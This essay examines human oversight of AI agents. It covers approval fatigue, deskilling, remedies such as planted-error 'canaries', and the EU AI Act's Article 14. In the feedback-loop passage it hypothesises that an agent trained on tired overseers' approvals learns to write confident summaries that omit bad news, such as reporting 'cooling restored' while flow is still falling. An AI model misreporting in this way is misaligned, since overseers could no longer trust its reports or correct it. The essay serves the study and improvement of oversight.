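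Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz had already applied lessons from aviation to AI assistants in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023). They expected people using these assistants to have the same difficulties with vigilance, takeover, deskilling and automation bias that Bainbridge and her successors had described. They suggested that designers consider having AI monitor people instead, as a spelling checker does. Fitts and his colleagues had also advised having machines monitor people.

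Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. In their account, agents can take costly or irreversible actions, and because developers build them to be flexible, nobody can list and test in advance everything they might do. Someone therefore has to judge their actions while they work. But that person is usually also the user, who wants the task finished, and the agent's plans, tools and intermediate results appear faster than she can read them. She starts to rely on shortcuts, and because the agent is doing the work, she also gets less of the practice that would help her spot its mistakes.

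One of these shortcuts is to approve whatever the agent proposes. Mitchell and colleagues call it approval fatigue when people have approved so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Suppose an agent asks for 120 approvals in a day. An overseer who spends 30 seconds on each needs an hour, while one who spends five seconds needs ten minutes. If only one request a month is harmful, the second overseer will look more productive on almost every day.

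The evidence for approval fatigue is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues did not measure it, but cite technical documents, developers' descriptions of their own work and earlier research on automation. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. The study shows that overseers use shortcuts, but not that their checking gets worse over a day or a year. The developers might have used the same shortcuts from the start because those shortcuts usually work.

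Their broader claim about lost ability combines several effects. Fatigue may disappear after a night's sleep, whereas a lost skill has to be relearned. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but people who do less of the work may show less activity without having lost any ability. Most studies of skill loss among AI users, such as Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers, examined people who had AI do part of their work. These studies did not compare active overseers with people who used the same agent and left the checking to someone else. When one person both uses and oversees the agent, it may make little practical difference which activity causes the loss, but it affects the remedy, because careful reviewing will not prevent a loss caused by using the agent.

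Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary is short and confidently worded. If training rewards the system for such approvals, later versions will produce more summaries that are easy to approve and harder to question. In the chemical plant, an agent might learn to write "cooling restored" and leave out that the flow was still falling slowly. This is plausible wherever developers train on approvals without checking them, but it remains a hypothesis.

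### Remedies for approval fatigue

Some of the proposed remedies reduce the number of decisions the overseer has to make. An organisation can specify which actions an agent may take alone, let a program check whatever doesn't require judgement, and have the agent present related changes together instead of one at a time. If the overseer in the example could safely leave 110 of the 120 requests to the agent, she would have six minutes of the same hour for each of the other ten. But it is hard to decide beforehand which 110 are harmless. Designers can do this well for routine work, but in a novel situation an action they listed as harmless may be dangerous.

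Other remedies make the overseer think before she approves. She might record her own view before she sees the agent's proposal, on the same reasoning as the critiquing tools for medical technologists. At an important step, the screen might display a prompt to state the assumption behind her approval. Mitchell and colleagues call such measures strategic friction. They need to be rare, since an overseer who has to answer the same question 120 times a day will soon start giving a stock answer.

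An organisation can also measure how well its overseers are checking by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. This gives clearer evidence than the time overseers spend on each request, which may fall because they have become careless or because they have learned to recognise ordinary requests. If an overseer catches 18 of 20 planted errors in the morning and 10 of 20 in the afternoon, she probably needs a break or a different task. The same method can test the agent, for example by deleting a file, asking the agent to summarise it, and checking whether it reports that the file is missing.

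Canaries have two limits as a test of readiness for unforeseen situations. Someone had to think of each planted error, so canaries measure whether overseers catch foreseeable mistakes. They also make errors more common, which may keep people alert during the test and so overstate how well they would do without planted errors. This effect is useful if the aim is to keep people alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers may be tempted to use it to judge performance rather than to improve oversight.

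The remaining measures concern people's jobs more than the software. Overseers would take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would have the expertise to judge the agent's output and would not gain personally from approving it. Managers would drop productivity targets that reward fast approval. Doing the work without AI is the measure most likely to preserve inventiveness. The others mainly help people detect a bad action, but an overseer who correctly rejects the agent's plan for cooling the vessel still has to think of a better one.

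Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report testing the whole set with AI agents. They acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Companies that sell agents therefore have a commercial reason to leave such measures out unless customers ask for them.

### Will people adapt, or become unnecessary?

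One objection is that people will get used to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often within a plan of many steps. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The first reply is a convincing account of why the task is difficult, but people might still learn to do it better. Those who oversee agents every day get much more practice with small failures than the operator of a trouble-free plant does, and may learn where the agents tend to go wrong. As agents improve, though, that practice will become rarer, and what people learn about one model's mistakes may not apply to the next.

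Other critics expect better explanations and more detailed records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that an overseer needs attention and knowledge to use them, and that she may accept a mistake because the explanation is persuasive. In the chemical plant, a display of the heat balance lets her check the agent's claim against the plant, while the agent's own account of why it opened a valve is another claim she has to check.

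The most far-reaching objection is that sufficiently reliable AI will make human oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that people will always have conflicting needs that no system can satisfy perfectly. This is reasonable for now, but it does not show that adding a person improves the result. Even Sellen and Horvitz, who want a human in charge, accept that machines may be more accurate at some diagnostic and predictive tasks and that human oversight does not always improve outcomes.

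Whether to keep a human overseer depends on the cases in which the AI fails, as it did with older machines. Suppose an agent handles 900 of 1,000 unfamiliar faults correctly. An overseer recognises half of its 100 failures and corrects 40 percent of those, so she prevents 20. If she also wrongly overrules 5 percent of its 900 good decisions and mishandles most of those faults herself, she causes more failures than she prevents. As the agent improves, she has fewer failures to correct and more good decisions to overrule. She can still be worth keeping if her corrections prevent the worst accidents, or if she intervenes only on strong evidence of trouble.

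ARC-AGI-3 tested people and machines separately, so its results can't settle this question. A more useful experiment would give people a mix of unfamiliar problems, some that a current AI system had solved and some that it had failed, without telling them which were which. It would measure how many of the system's failures they corrected and how many of its successes they turned into failures. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the problems would need to be harder and messier than games on a grid.

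### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and in running critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

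Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may achieve little. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, warning people that the diagnostic aid could fail did much less to keep them watchful than letting them see it fail in training. A provider that wanted to meet the article's purpose would let overseers practise with a system that makes mistakes, instead of warning them about bias in the manual.

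Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision. A remote assistant with 80 cars waiting may have the authority to override every car but no time to look at their cameras. To test whether the requirement works in practice, a regulator would have to observe overseers at their normal workload, preferably with some planted errors.

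Article 14 is also mostly about recognising and stopping a bad action, which is enough when stopping is safe. A company can halt a hiring system for a week while somebody reads the applications. But if an operator stops an AI system that is cooling a reactor vessel, the vessel keeps heating up, and she needs another way to cool it. The article requires that she be able to take control from the system, but it doesn't require anyone to make sure she would know what to do next.
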